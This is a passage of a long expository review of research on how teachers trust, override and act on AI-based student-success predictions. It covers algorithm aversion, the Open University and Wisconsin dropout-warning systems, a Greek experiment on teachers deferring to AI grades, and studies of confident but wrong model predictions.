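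### Whether it fits what the teacher knows

A teacher can also compare a prediction with her own view of the student. *Confirmation bias and trust*, a study of science teachers who had used several kinds of AI-based technology, found them reluctant to accept recommendations that contradicted what they already knew about their students.

This reluctance is often reasonable. The physics teacher who knows about the boy's printed book has better evidence than the platform. But a teacher who accepts only the predictions she already agrees with gets almost nothing from the tool, because she would have booked those students into the revision session anyway. The predictions that could change her decisions are the ones that surprise her, such as the flag on the girl who talks well in lessons but has stopped handing in work.

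When a prediction surprises the teacher, it would help her to ask what she knows that the tool doesn't. If she can name something specific, like the printed book, she has a good reason to depart from the prediction. A general feeling that the girl is fine is a weaker reason, because it may come from the same lively lessons that make the missing homework easy to overlook.

*Insights of Instructors and Advisors into an Early Prediction Model* (2022) describes a more welcoming reaction to a model that identified "non-thriving" students in an orientation course taken by all first-year undergraduates. The six instructors and advisers who gave their views mostly appreciated both the prediction and its timing. They suggested behaviours that might explain why a student wasn't thriving, mainly to do with motivation and engagement. They also wanted the model to use more data, including students' backgrounds,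 academic engagement and learning habits.

The participants' explanations show how people can make a prediction fit their own experience. That can help an adviser decide what to ask a student. But it is also easy to imagine a motivational problem for a student the model flagged by mistake, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the flag is right. With six participants, the study can suggest what teachers look for in a prediction but not how common these views are.

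The request for background data is difficult to meet. Such data might make the model more accurate and more credible to advisers, but it was also part of why the Ontario model in McConvey and colleagues' example flagged a first-generation student who was doing well.

### Who controls the tool

A teacher may think a tool is accurate and still not want it to make decisions for her. Nazaretsky, Ariely and colleagues (2022), in *Teachers’ trust in AI-powered educational technology and a professional development program*, call teacher agency "key to gaining their trust". They recommend letting teachers review, change and override an AI system's recommendations before students receive them.

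For a student-success tool, this could mean that an instructor sees a warning before the student does and can withhold it if the student has just explained an absence. Course Signals gave instructors some of this control, while the adviser in Ontario had much less.

Some survey evidence suggests that control matters in practice. Viberg and colleagues summarise a survey of 792 teachers in the United Arab Emirates, in which use of an adaptive learning platform was associated with trust, a sense of ownership of the platform, workload and ease of use. Control was therefore only one of several factors. An adaptive platform chooses exercises, so disagreeing with it has smaller consequences than disagreeing about whether a student is likely to drop out.

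Letting teachers override predictions can raise their trust in the tool without improving their decisions. A teacher may feel better about the tool because she can override it, then override the flag on a student who needs help and leave that student worse off. Whether overrides improve decisions depends on whether teachers know enough to choose the right predictions to override.

### Monitoring, authority and the institution

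Some distrust is unrelated to whether predictions are accurate. For *More Than Figures on Your Laptop*, Tsai, Whitelock-Wainwright and Gašević (2021) ran surveys and focus groups with teaching staff and students at a large UK university about learning analytics, the collection and analysis of data about students. Learning analytics includes student-success tools but also simpler displays of activity. The researchers traced distrust to three areas.

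- People saw numbers as subjective.
- They feared losing power.
- They had doubts about how the university would design and introduce the system.

The numbers in a student-success tool can be subjective, because people have to decide whether logins count as effort and what cut-off to use for flagging a student.

A lecturer who fears losing power may worry that managers will trust the dashboard over her judgement, or that they will count how many flags she has ignored. Nazaretsky and colleagues also mention fears of mass unemployment and loss of privacy. Kizilcec cites a 2014 study by Rienties in which most educators understood why a new student evaluation system was useful but still resisted it because of anxiety and mistrust.

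A lecturer who thinks managers are counting her contacts with flagged students might also follow flags she doesn't believe, to protect herself. An institution that looked only at the number of contacts would see this as successful adoption.

More information about uncertainty won't remove these fears. A wide range around Tom's risk score won't reassure a tutor who worries about how the university will use the record of her response. It might worry her more, because it leaves her responsible for a decision without clear guidance from the tool. She would need to know who can see her decisions and whether anyone will use them to assess her work. Tsai and colleagues recommend using policy procedures to maintain existing trust, and building more by dealing openly with the tensions that analytics creates among the people involved.

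Support from other people matters too. The teachers in the Emirates used their platform more when they had support from their community. Viberg and colleagues also cite a survey of 187 mathematics teachers in Malaysia, whose willingness to use such technology depended partly on their school's culture and on access to help. Both surveys report associations, which could arise because schools that support their teachers well may also buy better tools.

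### Do teachers avoid algorithms?

People sometimes prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does better, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described it in a series of experiments in 2015. Participants first saw a statistical model make forecasts, a person make forecasts, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's further forecasts or the person's. In several experiments, the task was to predict MBA students' performance from information in their applications.

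Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The model was better but imperfect, so these participants had seen it make mistakes. People seemed to forgive similar mistakes more easily when a human made them.

Kizilcec expects student-success tools to meet a lot of aversion to algorithms. People tend to trust humans more than algorithms when a task seems subjective or requires attention to what is unique about a person, and teachers could well see dropout that way. He suggests that they may judge a tool more harshly than a colleague for the same error. This prediction comes from research in other fields, not from studies of teachers. Kaufmann (2021), in *Algorithm appreciation or aversion?*, notes that initial research had found teachers, like other professionals, to be averse to algorithms. To examine this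 further, Kaufmann compared serving teachers with trainees, using behavioural data and questionnaires.

Williamson, Kizilcec, Fath and Heffernan (2025) found that educators preferred complex algorithms to simple ones. This seems to be evidence against a general dislike of algorithms, which might lead teachers to prefer a simple rule they could check for themselves.

But Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose between a model and a person, while the 2025 result is a preference for complex algorithms over simple ones. A teacher who trusts her own judgement most, a complex model second and a simple rule least would fit both findings. So a college can't conclude from the 2025 result that its advisers will accept a complex model's predictions over their own.

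Seeing a model make errors may also affect trust. In the 2015 experiments, people became less willing to use the model after watching it perform. This suggests that a teacher may welcome a new tool and then lose trust in it after a few wrong predictions. If the physics tool's errors are spread evenly and independently, a teacher with 30 students has about an 89% chance of getting at least one. The same teachers could therefore show appreciation in a survey before the tool arrives and aversion in one at the end of term.

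The third difference is how much the person knows about the student. The forecasters in the MBA task had never met the students and had only the application data, so when they rejected a better model they were usually making a mistake. A school teacher has months of contact with a pupil, so she will sometimes be right to reject a model's prediction, even if her refusal looks like the same aversion on a questionnaire. A lecturer with three hundred first-year students is closer to the MBA forecasters and has less reason to overrule the model.

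The findings don't contradict each other, because the studies made different comparisons. It is less certain whether teachers' experience of errors and knowledge of the student also explain the findings. An experiment could test this by giving the same teachers the same predictions, attributing some to a colleague and some to a model, and asking for decisions before and after the teachers learn of errors. The instructors whom Howley interviewed and the six who discussed the non-thriving model give us reason to doubt that teachers are averse to every prediction from an algorithm.

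### When two models disagree

*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025) compares reactions to advice from people and from models more directly. Swamy and her co-workers interviewed 15 learning scientists from five countries, all of whom also held teaching posts and had more than five years' experience. They asked each participant to imagine teaching a course with more than 100 students and getting advice about some of them from two teaching assistants. In a second version, the advice came from two models with the same design and information, each 96.65% accurate. The interviewers told participants that the models had exactly the same information as the assistants.

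Each version had three students, and the two advisers disagreed more with each one. Both thought the first student was struggling, but gave slightly different reasons. They also agreed about the second student, but for completely different reasons. For the third, they made different predictions.

Trust in the assistants stayed about the same, while trust in the models fell as the disagreement grew. There was a large drop at the second student, even though the models still made the same prediction. All 15 participants found it believable that two assistants could agree that a student was struggling but disagree about why, but three couldn't imagine this happening with two models of the same design.

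In a separate experiment, Swamy trained five models on the same online course, changing only the random starting settings. Their accuracy was very similar, but one model gave no weight to the time students spent on videos in week 10, while another gave it considerable weight.

About 70% of participants explained their different reactions by mentioning human qualities of the assistants, such as personal connections with students. Six of the 15 said that the models had incomplete information, although the interviewers had told them that the models and assistants had the same information. About a third described models as objective and assistants as subjective, but they disagreed on whether objectivity was an advantage. One participant would tolerate a larger margin of error from humans and expected models "to be coherent in their predictions". Another wanted feedback from teachers who had used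 a model, and would trust that feedback more than the usual technical tests.

Some loss of trust in the models was justified. Each model is right 96.65% of the time, so out of 1,000 students each would be wrong about 33 or 34, and the two could make opposite predictions for at most 67. When two pass-or-fail predictions conflict, exactly one is right, and because the models are equally accurate, each would be right in half of those cases. Either model is therefore no better than a coin toss for the students on whom they disagree, and the third student may well be one of them.

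Participants had good reason to doubt the models' explanations for the second student, and so to be unsure what kind of help to offer, but they had no new reason to doubt that the student was struggling. When two equally accurate models agree, their shared prediction is right at least as often as either model is overall. The assistants' conflicting predictions about the third student were also a warning, which participants seem to have ignored.

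The comparison wasn't perfectly even. Participants were told how accurate the models were but not how accurate the assistants were, and the models' high score may have led them to expect more consistency. The scenarios were also imaginary, and the participants, 15 specialists in learning science, probably know more about models than most teachers do. Even so, the difference in tolerance is relevant to any tool that discloses uncertainty.

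Suppose a university shows Tom's tutor that one model estimates his risk at 0.10 and an equally accurate one estimates it at 0.50. The university wants her to contact his old college and find out which estimate is closer. If she reacts as Swamy's participants did, she may decide that the models are unreliable and stop trusting Leah's score too, although the models give Leah similar scores. The disclosure would then lower her trust in all the scores, when it should have lowered her trust only in Tom's.

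The university might avoid some of this by telling tutors in advance that equally good models often disagree about unusual students, and by showing them how often the models agree. It could also show a single range from 0.10 to 0.50, which may look less like a contradiction. Swamy's interviews did not test either approach, but several participants preferred measurable reasons that they could confirm themselves, which suggests that teachers want something they can check. For Tom, that could be a note that the training data contains only six transfer students like him.

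When participants chose which problems to act on, such as a student's low number of correct answers, they sometimes picked reasons from a model they had just said they didn't trust.

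## What teachers do with predictions, including wrong ones

Swamy's participants gave opinions about imaginary students, but tutors at the Open University, a British distance-learning university, get predictions about real ones. Some tutors also act on predictions from a model they say they don't trust.

### Thirty tutors and a traffic light

The university's Early Alert Indicator dashboard shows tutors each student's assignment marks and weekly clicks on the course website. It also shows a prediction from OU Analyse, which combines four models and colours each student red, amber or green according to how likely they are to hand in the next assignment. Olney, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Living in LA (P)LA Land?*, interviewed 30 science and technology tutors who had access to the dashboard in 2017–18. The tutors described five things that prompted them to use it, and some mentioned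 more than one.

| Prompt | Tutors |
|---|---|
| Wanting to confirm a suspicion about a student, or be reassured | 21 |
| A particular moment, such as an assignment deadline or a reminder from the course team | 9 |
| An alert, meaning a prediction that made them act, or would have, if nothing else contradicted it | 7 |
| Curiosity about the tool | 5 |
| No particular reason | 4 |

Tutors most often used the dashboard to check whether a student's clicks supported a worry they already had, often before making a phone call. This can give a hesitant tutor the confidence to call, and six tutors found the data useful for structuring a difficult conversation. But used this way, the dashboard can't give early warning about a student nobody was worried about. Of the seven tutors who mentioned alerts, only one could describe a specific case in which the tool had revealed an unknown problem and, in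 the tutor's opinion, kept the student on the course.

Twenty-five of the 30 tutors criticised the predictions, many because they had seen errors in both directions. Tutors generally found the descriptive data much more useful. If a student hasn't opened the course website for two weeks, the tutor knows what that means and what to ask about, but a red light provides neither piece of information. The tutors also didn't know how the models had produced the red lights.

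The models could also work better in some courses than in others. Three of the ten courses in the pilot taught mainly from printed material, so their students could study hard without clicking on anything. The tutor who called the predictions "completely wrong" taught one of these three. Two other courses were running for the first time and had no past students for the models to learn from. Tutors most wanted information about their students in the first few weeks, but they understood the predictions to be unreliable until the first assignment was in. By then they had mostly got to know the students themselves.

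Log-ins fell as the courses went on. Across the ten courses, Olney and colleagues counted 765 weekly tutor visits in the first 11 weeks, 384 in roughly the next 11, and 205 after that. Two courses had finished by the last period, but visits in the other eight also fell, from 636 to 310 to 205. The interviewees had volunteered, so they were probably keener on the tool than most of their colleagues. Even so, 11 said it had contributed nothing to how they supported students, and the other 19 described only a limited contribution.

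One tutor in the interviews both distrusted the predictions and relied on them. Olney and colleagues identify each tutor by a code, and the tutor who said "I don't trust OU Analyze" has the same code as the one whose student stayed on the course after an alert. This isn't necessarily inconsistent because, as with Leah and Tom, a quick phone call can be worth making even when the flag is probably wrong.

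### Whether students did better

*Empowering online teachers through predictive learning analytics* (Herodotou, Hlosta and colleagues, 2019) compared teachers' use of OU Analyse with the results of more than 14,000 students on 15 undergraduate courses. Of the 559 teachers, 189 had access to the tool. The students who benefited most had teachers who made "average" use of it, opening it in 10% to 40% of the weeks (about 3 to 13 weeks of a 32-week course) and contacting students it flagged. After adjustment for differences in academic performance, these students did significantly better than the same teachers' students a year earlier, when the teachers had no predictions.

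Comparing teachers' results with their own from the previous year addresses the objection that conscientious teachers both log in more and get better results, but it doesn't account for changes between years. Teachers chose how often to open the dashboard, and a tutor with more free time in the second year might have opened it more often and also answered emails faster. Her students would then have done better even if the predictions were useless. The course or its assignments may also have changed.

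The definition of average use also combines looking at predictions with contacting students. The improvement could come entirely from the contact, and tutors could have chosen whom to contact without predictions, using a list of students who hadn't logged in. The middle group did best, but if the predictions themselves were responsible, the students of more frequent users should have done at least as well. Perhaps tutors check most often when a group is already in trouble. The university could test whether access to predictions helps by giving it to a random half of its tutors and comparing the results of all students in both halves, including those whose tutors never log in.

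*Predictive learning analytics*, an article from the Society for Learning Analytics Research, describes an encouraging case in which an engineering student called Emma had personal difficulties after giving birth. The predictions helped her teacher notice, the teacher extended an assignment deadline, and Emma finished the course with 80%. Her case shows how a prediction can help when the teacher has a simple way to respond, but not how often that happens.

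### Wisconsin's dropout labels

Stronger evidence on what happens to students comes from Wisconsin, which ran a Dropout Early Warning System for its state schools from 2012 to 2023. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 students from eighth grade, at about age 13, until they should have finished high school. The system scored each student's chance of graduating on time and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. School counsellors mainly used the scores and labels to decide which new high-school students to look at first.

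The model ranked students fairly well. Nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and under 70% of those labeled high-risk. The model scored 0.80 on the same ranking measure on which EAB's South Dakota model scored 0.78.

Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores considerably understated students' chances of graduating. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a guide for school staff, explained that a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar earlier students had graduated on time. But among students who really had an 80% chance of graduating, White students had scores of about 35 and non-White students about 60.

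Perdomo and colleagues call this miscalibration "benign", because students with higher scores still graduated more often and schools used the scores mainly for ranking. That is reasonable within each group, but as they point out, a school that worked down a single list would reach White students before non-White students at equal risk. The error also matters when a counsellor takes the score literally in deciding whether a student needs a meeting.

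Wisconsin did disclose some uncertainty. Each score had a margin of error, and the state set the cut-off at 78.5. A student was labelled high-risk if the score plus the margin was below the cut-off, low-risk if the score minus the margin was above it, and "moderate" if the range included it. A counsellor could easily read "moderate" as medium risk, when it meant that the prediction was too uncertain to place the student above or below the cut-off. The margin was also about 3 points for nearly everyone, so it couldn't help staff see which students' predictions were less certain.

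### What a high-risk label changed

The labels let researchers estimate whether the system helped, using a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. With a margin of 3 points, the system labeled a student with a score of 75.4 high risk and one with 75.6 moderate risk. Two such students are practically identical apart from the label, so any jump in graduation rates at the cutoff is probably due to what schools did in response to the label.

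Perdomo and colleagues estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the data are consistent with a large benefit, no effect or slight harm. For the moderate label compared with the low one, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The main estimate is imprecise because only 1,888 students had scores close enough to the boundary, and it doesn't show what the label did for students with much lower scores.

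The estimate measures the effect of the whole process, in which someone had to open the dashboard, take the label seriously and offer help that worked. Perdomo and colleagues included only the roughly two-thirds of districts that logged in at least once a year. A district could download every score in one visit, so the logs don't show who read them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and didn't systematically record what schools did. If the true effect is close to zero, counsellors may have ignored the labels, or they may have acted on every one but offered help that didn't work.

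Other warning systems have also had little effect in randomised trials. Perdomo and colleagues summarise one trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions and no fewer students with low grade averages. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

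Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual predictions. They built one model with all the available information and another with only facts about schools and districts, such as size and local income. Of the 11% of students whom the full model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the simpler model. If help adds 5 points to any struggling student's chance of graduating, helping the students on either list does equal good. But if help benefits only students who would otherwise drop out, as in the calculation for Leah and Tom, the full model's list is better, because it contains 39 such students per hundred rather than 32.

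Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site that investigates technology, that predictions for whole schools or districts would be "much more actionable". The state could use them, for instance, to decide where to pay for smaller classes, but they would give a teacher no reason to choose one pupil over another in the same school. In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused the system and told districts it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of school staff.

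### How much weight a recommendation carries

Neither the Open University's logs nor Wisconsin's graduation rates show how far a prediction changed a particular decision. For that, researchers need to control what else the teacher sees. Mai, Köchling and Wehner (2021), in *‘This Student Needs to Stay Back’*, did this online with 372 instructors from German schools and universities. In each of 16 rounds, an instructor saw two invented learners and chose the better performer. The profiles varied in five ways:

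- name and picture
- pattern of activity on a learning platform
- number of optional online exams taken, out of 18
- amount of parental support
- the platform's verdict, either "Promotion is recommended" or "Promotion is endangered", where promotion means moving up to the next school year

The researchers estimated from the instructors' choices how much each feature mattered. The number of exams taken had the most weight, at 32.6% of the total, followed by the platform's verdict at 26.3%, the activity pattern at 20.7%, parental support at 12.5%, and name and picture at 7.9%. On the researchers' scale, changing the verdict from "endangered" to "recommended" helped a learner by about 115 points, compared with 76 for raising the number of exams from 3 to 9. Instructors varied a lot, so the verdict probably mattered much less to some of them than it did on average.

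A weight of 26.3% means that the platform's verdict accounted for about a quarter of the combined influence of these five features, over the ranges the researchers chose. It is not the share of cases in which instructors followed the platform. The verdict would probably have counted for less if the profiles had included exam marks. Because the learners were invented and had no true results, the experiment can show how much instructors relied on the verdict, but not whether they relied on it too much.

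Mai and colleagues find the weight participants gave the platform's verdict surprising, because participants didn't know what information the platform had used. However, the instructions in the paper's appendix list reading activity, meeting deadlines, forum participation and written work among the platform's indicators of risk. An instructor could reasonably treat the verdict as a summary of things the profile didn't show. The instructors also didn't know the learners personally, and Mai and colleagues suggest that this makes the task more like a university lecturer's than a school teacher's.

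Still, the Open University tutors mostly preferred their own records and conversations to the predictions, whereas the German instructors, who had only the platform's information, gave considerable weight to a prediction from a system they had never used.

### A wrong score from a colleague or an AI

An experiment that measures over-reliance needs advice that is known to be wrong. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment of this kind with 1,339 serving teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject with a suggested score of 5 out of 10, beside a list that marked each of the answer's five parts as correct or incorrect.

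The experimenters randomly varied whether teachers read that a colleague or an AI grading system had given the suggested score of 5, and whether that score was too harsh or too lenient. In the harsh version, four of the five parts were correct, so the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one part was correct, so the work deserved 2. Teachers then entered the grade they thought was right. Goulas and colleagues measured the distance between that grade and the correct one, which they call the grading fairness gap. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it had a gap of 0.

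| Suggested score | Correct score | Average gap, colleague's score | Average gap, AI's score | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (harsh) | 8 | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| 5 (lenient) | 2 | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

When the score was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought the score came from an AI rather than a colleague. The paper's text gives the difference as 0.302 points, or 22% of the gap under a colleague's name. When the score was too lenient, there was no significant difference, but that estimate is so imprecise that, taken alone, it can't rule out an effect as large as the harsh one. A further analysis of both versions together found a significant difference between them.

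The AI label accounts for only a small part of the remaining error. Even when a harsh score was attributed to a colleague, teachers were off by an average of 1.4 points, although they could have counted the correct parts. With lenient scores, they were off by more than 1.8 points under either label. Some of this error is probably due to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The experiment can't show how much, because no group marked the same exercise without a suggested score. Some teachers may also have disagreed that one correct part in five deserved 2 points.

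Among teachers who saw a harsh score, the AI label had a clear effect on those under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated their technological skills highly. For their counterparts, the effect was small and not significant. In a Monash University press release, Megalokonomou calls it "counterintuitive and concerning" that the teachers most likely to be enthusiastic about AI defer to it most. The paper's conclusion is more cautious because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap.

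### Why the effect is larger than the difference in averages

The two averages for harsh scores differ by 0.200 points, or 14%, while the adjusted difference is 0.300. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average over many experiments, but in any single experiment they differ a little by chance, which can hide part of an effect.

Suppose literature teachers' scores differ from a colleague's by 2.0 and from an AI's by 2.3, while maths teachers' scores differ by 1.0 and 1.3. The AI label adds 0.3 in both subjects. By chance, literature teachers make up 55% of the colleague group but only 45% of the AI group. The average gap is 0.55 × 2.0 + 0.45 × 1.0 = 1.55 in the colleague group and 0.45 × 2.3 + 0.55 × 1.3 = 1.75 in the AI group. These averages differ by only 0.2 because the AI group has more maths teachers, whose gaps are smaller. Comparing teachers within each subject gives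 the full difference of 0.3.

When Goulas and colleagues made this kind of comparison within subjects and counties, the estimate rose from 0.200 to 0.264. It rose to 0.300 when they adjusted for age, education, experience and how generously each teacher had marked an earlier exercise. The adjusted estimate is legitimate, but its confidence interval also includes 0.200, so the evidence that the label matters is stronger than the evidence that its effect is exactly 22%.

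### Lower ratings, more deference

The title of Monash University's press release for this experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, misleadingly uses "trust" to mean reliance. After grading, teachers rated the source of the score from −5 to +5 on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood its reasoning. They rated the AI well below the colleague in both versions. At the end of the survey, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and their average rating of whether it was ethical was −1.33. These teachers trusted the AI less than a colleague but left more of its harsh error uncorrected, so a survey alone would have wrongly suggested that they were unlikely to defer to it.

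Goulas and colleagues explain the effect mainly by perceived ability. Their mediation analysis estimates how much of the AI label's effect passes through a particular rating. It multiplies the change in the rating caused by the label by the amount the gap grows with each extra point of the rating. For harsh scores, the product was 0.218 for ability, which the paper counts as 73% of the total effect, and 0.143 for responsibility, or 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap and the researchers tested each one separately.

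The result for ability fits the teachers' ratings in the lenient version but is hard to reconcile with them in the harsh version. With lenient scores, teachers rated the AI's ability about 2 points lower than the colleague's and corrected the AI more. The product was −0.285, so each extra point of perceived ability went with a gap about 0.14 points larger. If the same link held for harsh scores, teachers would have had to rate the AI's ability about 1.5 points *higher* than the colleague's to give a product of +0.218. The paper describes the mediation that way, but it also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability lower in both versions.

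The product would also be positive if both numbers were negative. That would mean the AI label lowered teachers' opinion of the grader's ability, and that teachers with a lower opinion corrected less of its error. This would be strange, and it would not be a case of teachers deferring to a machine because it seemed competent. Adjusting for teachers' characteristics could reverse the difference in ratings, but that would be surprising after random assignment.

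The ratings may instead help explain why the two versions differed. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, but the gap was smaller when the score was harsh, perhaps because people tend to see severity as a sign of competence. Teachers might then discount a harsh AI less than a lenient one. This doesn't explain why they corrected the harsh AI less than a colleague they rated higher. Teachers also gave their ratings after choosing a grade, so those who kept the 5 might have rated its source more favorably to justify their decision. Goulas and colleagues call the mediation results suggestive for reasons like these. The random assignment shows that the label changed teachers' grades, but the reason remains uncertain.

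### From marks to risk scores

An overly harsh score resembles a flag on a student who would have passed. If the results carried over to predictions, the physics teacher would be slower to dismiss the tool's mistaken flag on the boy with the printed book than the same warning from a colleague. The experiment found no extra deference to the AI when scores were too lenient, an error that resembles predicting a pass for a student who then fails.

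These findings may not carry over to student-success predictions. The teachers were marking finished work, and a list beside it showed what was right and wrong. A teacher who receives a risk score in October has nothing comparable to check it against, which could make her defer more, although she may also know the student, which could make her defer less. Some of the Greek teachers wrote that an AI can't know about a pupil's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances. The exercise gave them no such information, so the experiment tested whether they would overrule a visible error, not whether they could catch one from what they knew about a student.

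The stakes were also low, since no real student received the grade and the survey typically took about seven minutes. Each teacher saw only one suggested score, so nobody could notice that the AI was unreliable and become more careful. Teachers saw a plain 5 out of 10, with no range, confidence level or record of past accuracy to suggest that the score needed a closer look.

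## Confident errors, and what educators said when told about them

Even when a tool shows how confident it is, a teacher has little reason to look further if the risk score is close to 0 or 1, although the score may be wrong. In *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, Galici, Käser and colleagues (2023) looked for predictions that were both extreme and wrong in six courses, then asked educators how they would feel about a tool that warned of such predictions. According to the paper, nobody had explored this weakness in student-success models before.

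### Student A

The paper opens with an invented first-year student, Student A, in a flipped maths course, where students watch videos and do exercises on a platform before class, then solve problems together in class. The prediction model uses the records of earlier students, most of whom already knew a lot of maths, spent little time on the videos and passed. The model therefore associates low video time with passing. Student A also spends little time on the videos, but because they are struggling. The model predicts that Student A is very likely to pass, so the teaching team, which is short of time, does not intervene, and Student A fails.

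Student H, also invented, behaves like a typical failing student but knows enough maths to pass. The model has no data on prior knowledge, so it can't distinguish Student A from a strong student who skips the videos, or Student H from a weak student.

To find such cases in real data, Galici and colleagues measured model confidence. Their models give each student a risk score p and predict failure if p is 0.5 or more. Confidence is the distance from that cut-off:

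c = |p − 0.5|.

It runs from 0, for a score of exactly 0.5, to 0.5, for a score of 0 or 1. They counted a prediction as confident if c was at least 0.25, which means a risk score of 0.25 or less, or 0.75 or more. This gives three groups:

- known knowns, where the model is confident and right
- known unknowns, where the model is not confident, whether or not it is right
- unknown unknowns, where the model is confident and wrong

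The table sorts Student A, Student H, Leah, Tom and a strong student who skips the videos. The results, and all scores except Leah's and Tom's, are illustrative.

| Student | Risk score | Confidence | Prediction | Result | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 0.10 | 0.40 | Pass | Failed | Unknown unknown |
| Strong student | 0.10 | 0.40 | Pass | Passed | Known known |
| Leah | 0.30 | 0.20 | Pass | Passed | Known unknown |
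| Tom | 0.30 | 0.20 | Pass | Failed | Known unknown |
| Student H | 0.85 | 0.35 | Fail | Passed | Unknown unknown |

A teacher can tell from their scores that Leah and Tom are doubtful cases, but cannot tell Student A from the strong student until the exam results arrive.

Some unknown unknowns happen by chance. If 100 students each have a calibrated risk score of 0.10, ten will fail on average, and all ten will count as unknown unknowns. A blind spot, by contrast, is a kind of student who fails much more often than the scores imply. Galici and colleagues counted confident errors but did not compare the count with the number expected from the scores, so their results can't show how many of the errors came from blind spots.

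Which predictions count as confident also depends on the cut-off of 0.5. In the earlier calculation, a tutor should contact any student with a risk above 0.25. A student with a score of 0.24 is a confident pass on this measure, but is only just below the threshold for a phone call.

### Forests and neural networks in six courses

Three of the six courses were flipped courses at a European university, with 147 to 292 students each. The other three were massive open online courses (MOOCs) taught by staff of the same university, with 2,423 to 18,702 students each. For each student and week, the models used 45 measures of behaviour on the platform, such as how often the student paused a video, how many problems they clicked on and whether they kept to the schedule.

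Galici and colleagues compared a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, with a neural network that processes a student's weeks as a sequence. They tested both models only on students who were not in the training data. The two were often about equally accurate. Both did better on the MOOCs than on the flipped courses, probably because the platform recorded most of what MOOC students did but only the preparation of students in flipped courses.

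However, the two models differed in confidence. In the flipped courses, the forests gave many students scores near 0.5 and produced more known unknowns than unknown unknowns. The networks gave more extreme scores and produced more unknown unknowns than known unknowns. Confident errors were split about evenly between students who passed and students who failed. The pattern was similar in the MOOCs, where the percentages were lower but could still represent many students, since 2% of a course with 15,394 students is about 300 people.

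Whether a teacher is better off with the more cautious model depends on how many students she has time to check. Suppose two models each make wrong predictions for 25 of the same 100 students. The cautious model gives 60 students a score near the cut-off, and 20 of its errors are among them. The confident model gives 20 students such a score, and 8 of its errors are among them. A teacher with time to check 60 students would find 20 errors with the cautious model. With the confident model, she would find 8 by checking the 20 students near the cut-off, and another 8 or 9 if she checked 40 of the others at random. But if she could check only 20 students, she would find about 7 errors with the cautious model and 8 with the confident one.

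Galici and colleagues prefer models whose scores reflect uncertainty. They suspect that the networks' output function and training objective push scores towards 0 and 1. The courses' small size may also have contributed, because a flexible network can fit a few hundred students so closely that its scores for new students are too extreme. Forests do not always produce less extreme scores, though. In the German computer science courses that Schwerter and colleagues studied, the methods combining many trees were the ones whose uncorrected scores were often too extreme.

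Running a network many times also may not expose its confident errors, such as the firm predictions of failure on hard questions that Mitton and colleagues found.

### Behaviour that could mean two things

Galici and colleagues then looked for what unknown unknowns had in common. They numbered the groups 0 for known knowns, 1 for known unknowns and 2 for unknown unknowns. They fitted a linear regression to predict this number from the 45 behaviours, averaged over the course, along with gender and geographical origin.

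In the flipped courses, students with higher group numbers tended to play, pause and change the speed of videos often, and to click on many videos and problems. Most students who passed also did these things. Galici and colleagues suggest that some students rewatch a video to think it over and others because they are lost, and that the models confidently predicted a pass for both. This is almost the opposite of Student A's case, where the misleading sign was watching too little. In the MOOCs, the main sign was working ahead of schedule, which could mean that a student was keen or was only looking at what came next.

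The regression explained little of the variation between students, and very little with either model for a MOOC on functional programming. The results are also hard to interpret because the numbering places known unknowns (1) halfway between known knowns (0) and unknown unknowns (2). Suppose 60% of students who pause a lot are known unknowns, 30% of students who rarely pause are unknown unknowns, and the rest of both groups are known knowns. Both groups would average 0.6, so the regression would show no link between pausing and the numbering, even though every confident error was about a student who rarely paused.

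The regression also puts Student A and Student H in the same group, although one behaves like a student who will pass and the other like a student who will fail. Because confident errors are split evenly between these two kinds, their behaviours could largely cancel out in the results.

### Why not train a second model to find the errors?

Galici and colleagues reject the idea of a second model that predicts which students are unknown unknowns, because if it could find the errors, developers could use it to correct the first model. If it picked out 50 students with risk scores of 0.10, and 30 of them went on to fail, the developers should raise those scores to 0.60, and no separate warning would be necessary. A second model that uses the same data will usually lack the same information as the first. It would also add complexity and possibly its own biases, and there would be few examples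 to train it on.

This argument is convincing for a detector that shows whether a prediction is too high or too low, but weaker for one that only flags students unlike those in its data. For Tom, a tool could report that its data include only six similar students, even if it could not determine whether his score is too high or too low. That would not help Student A, whose records look like those of hundreds of students who passed.

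Galici and colleagues would rather tell instructors about the typical kinds of student the model misjudges. An instructor could then consider what information is missing and perhaps get the university to collect it.

### Sixty lecturers and the same records

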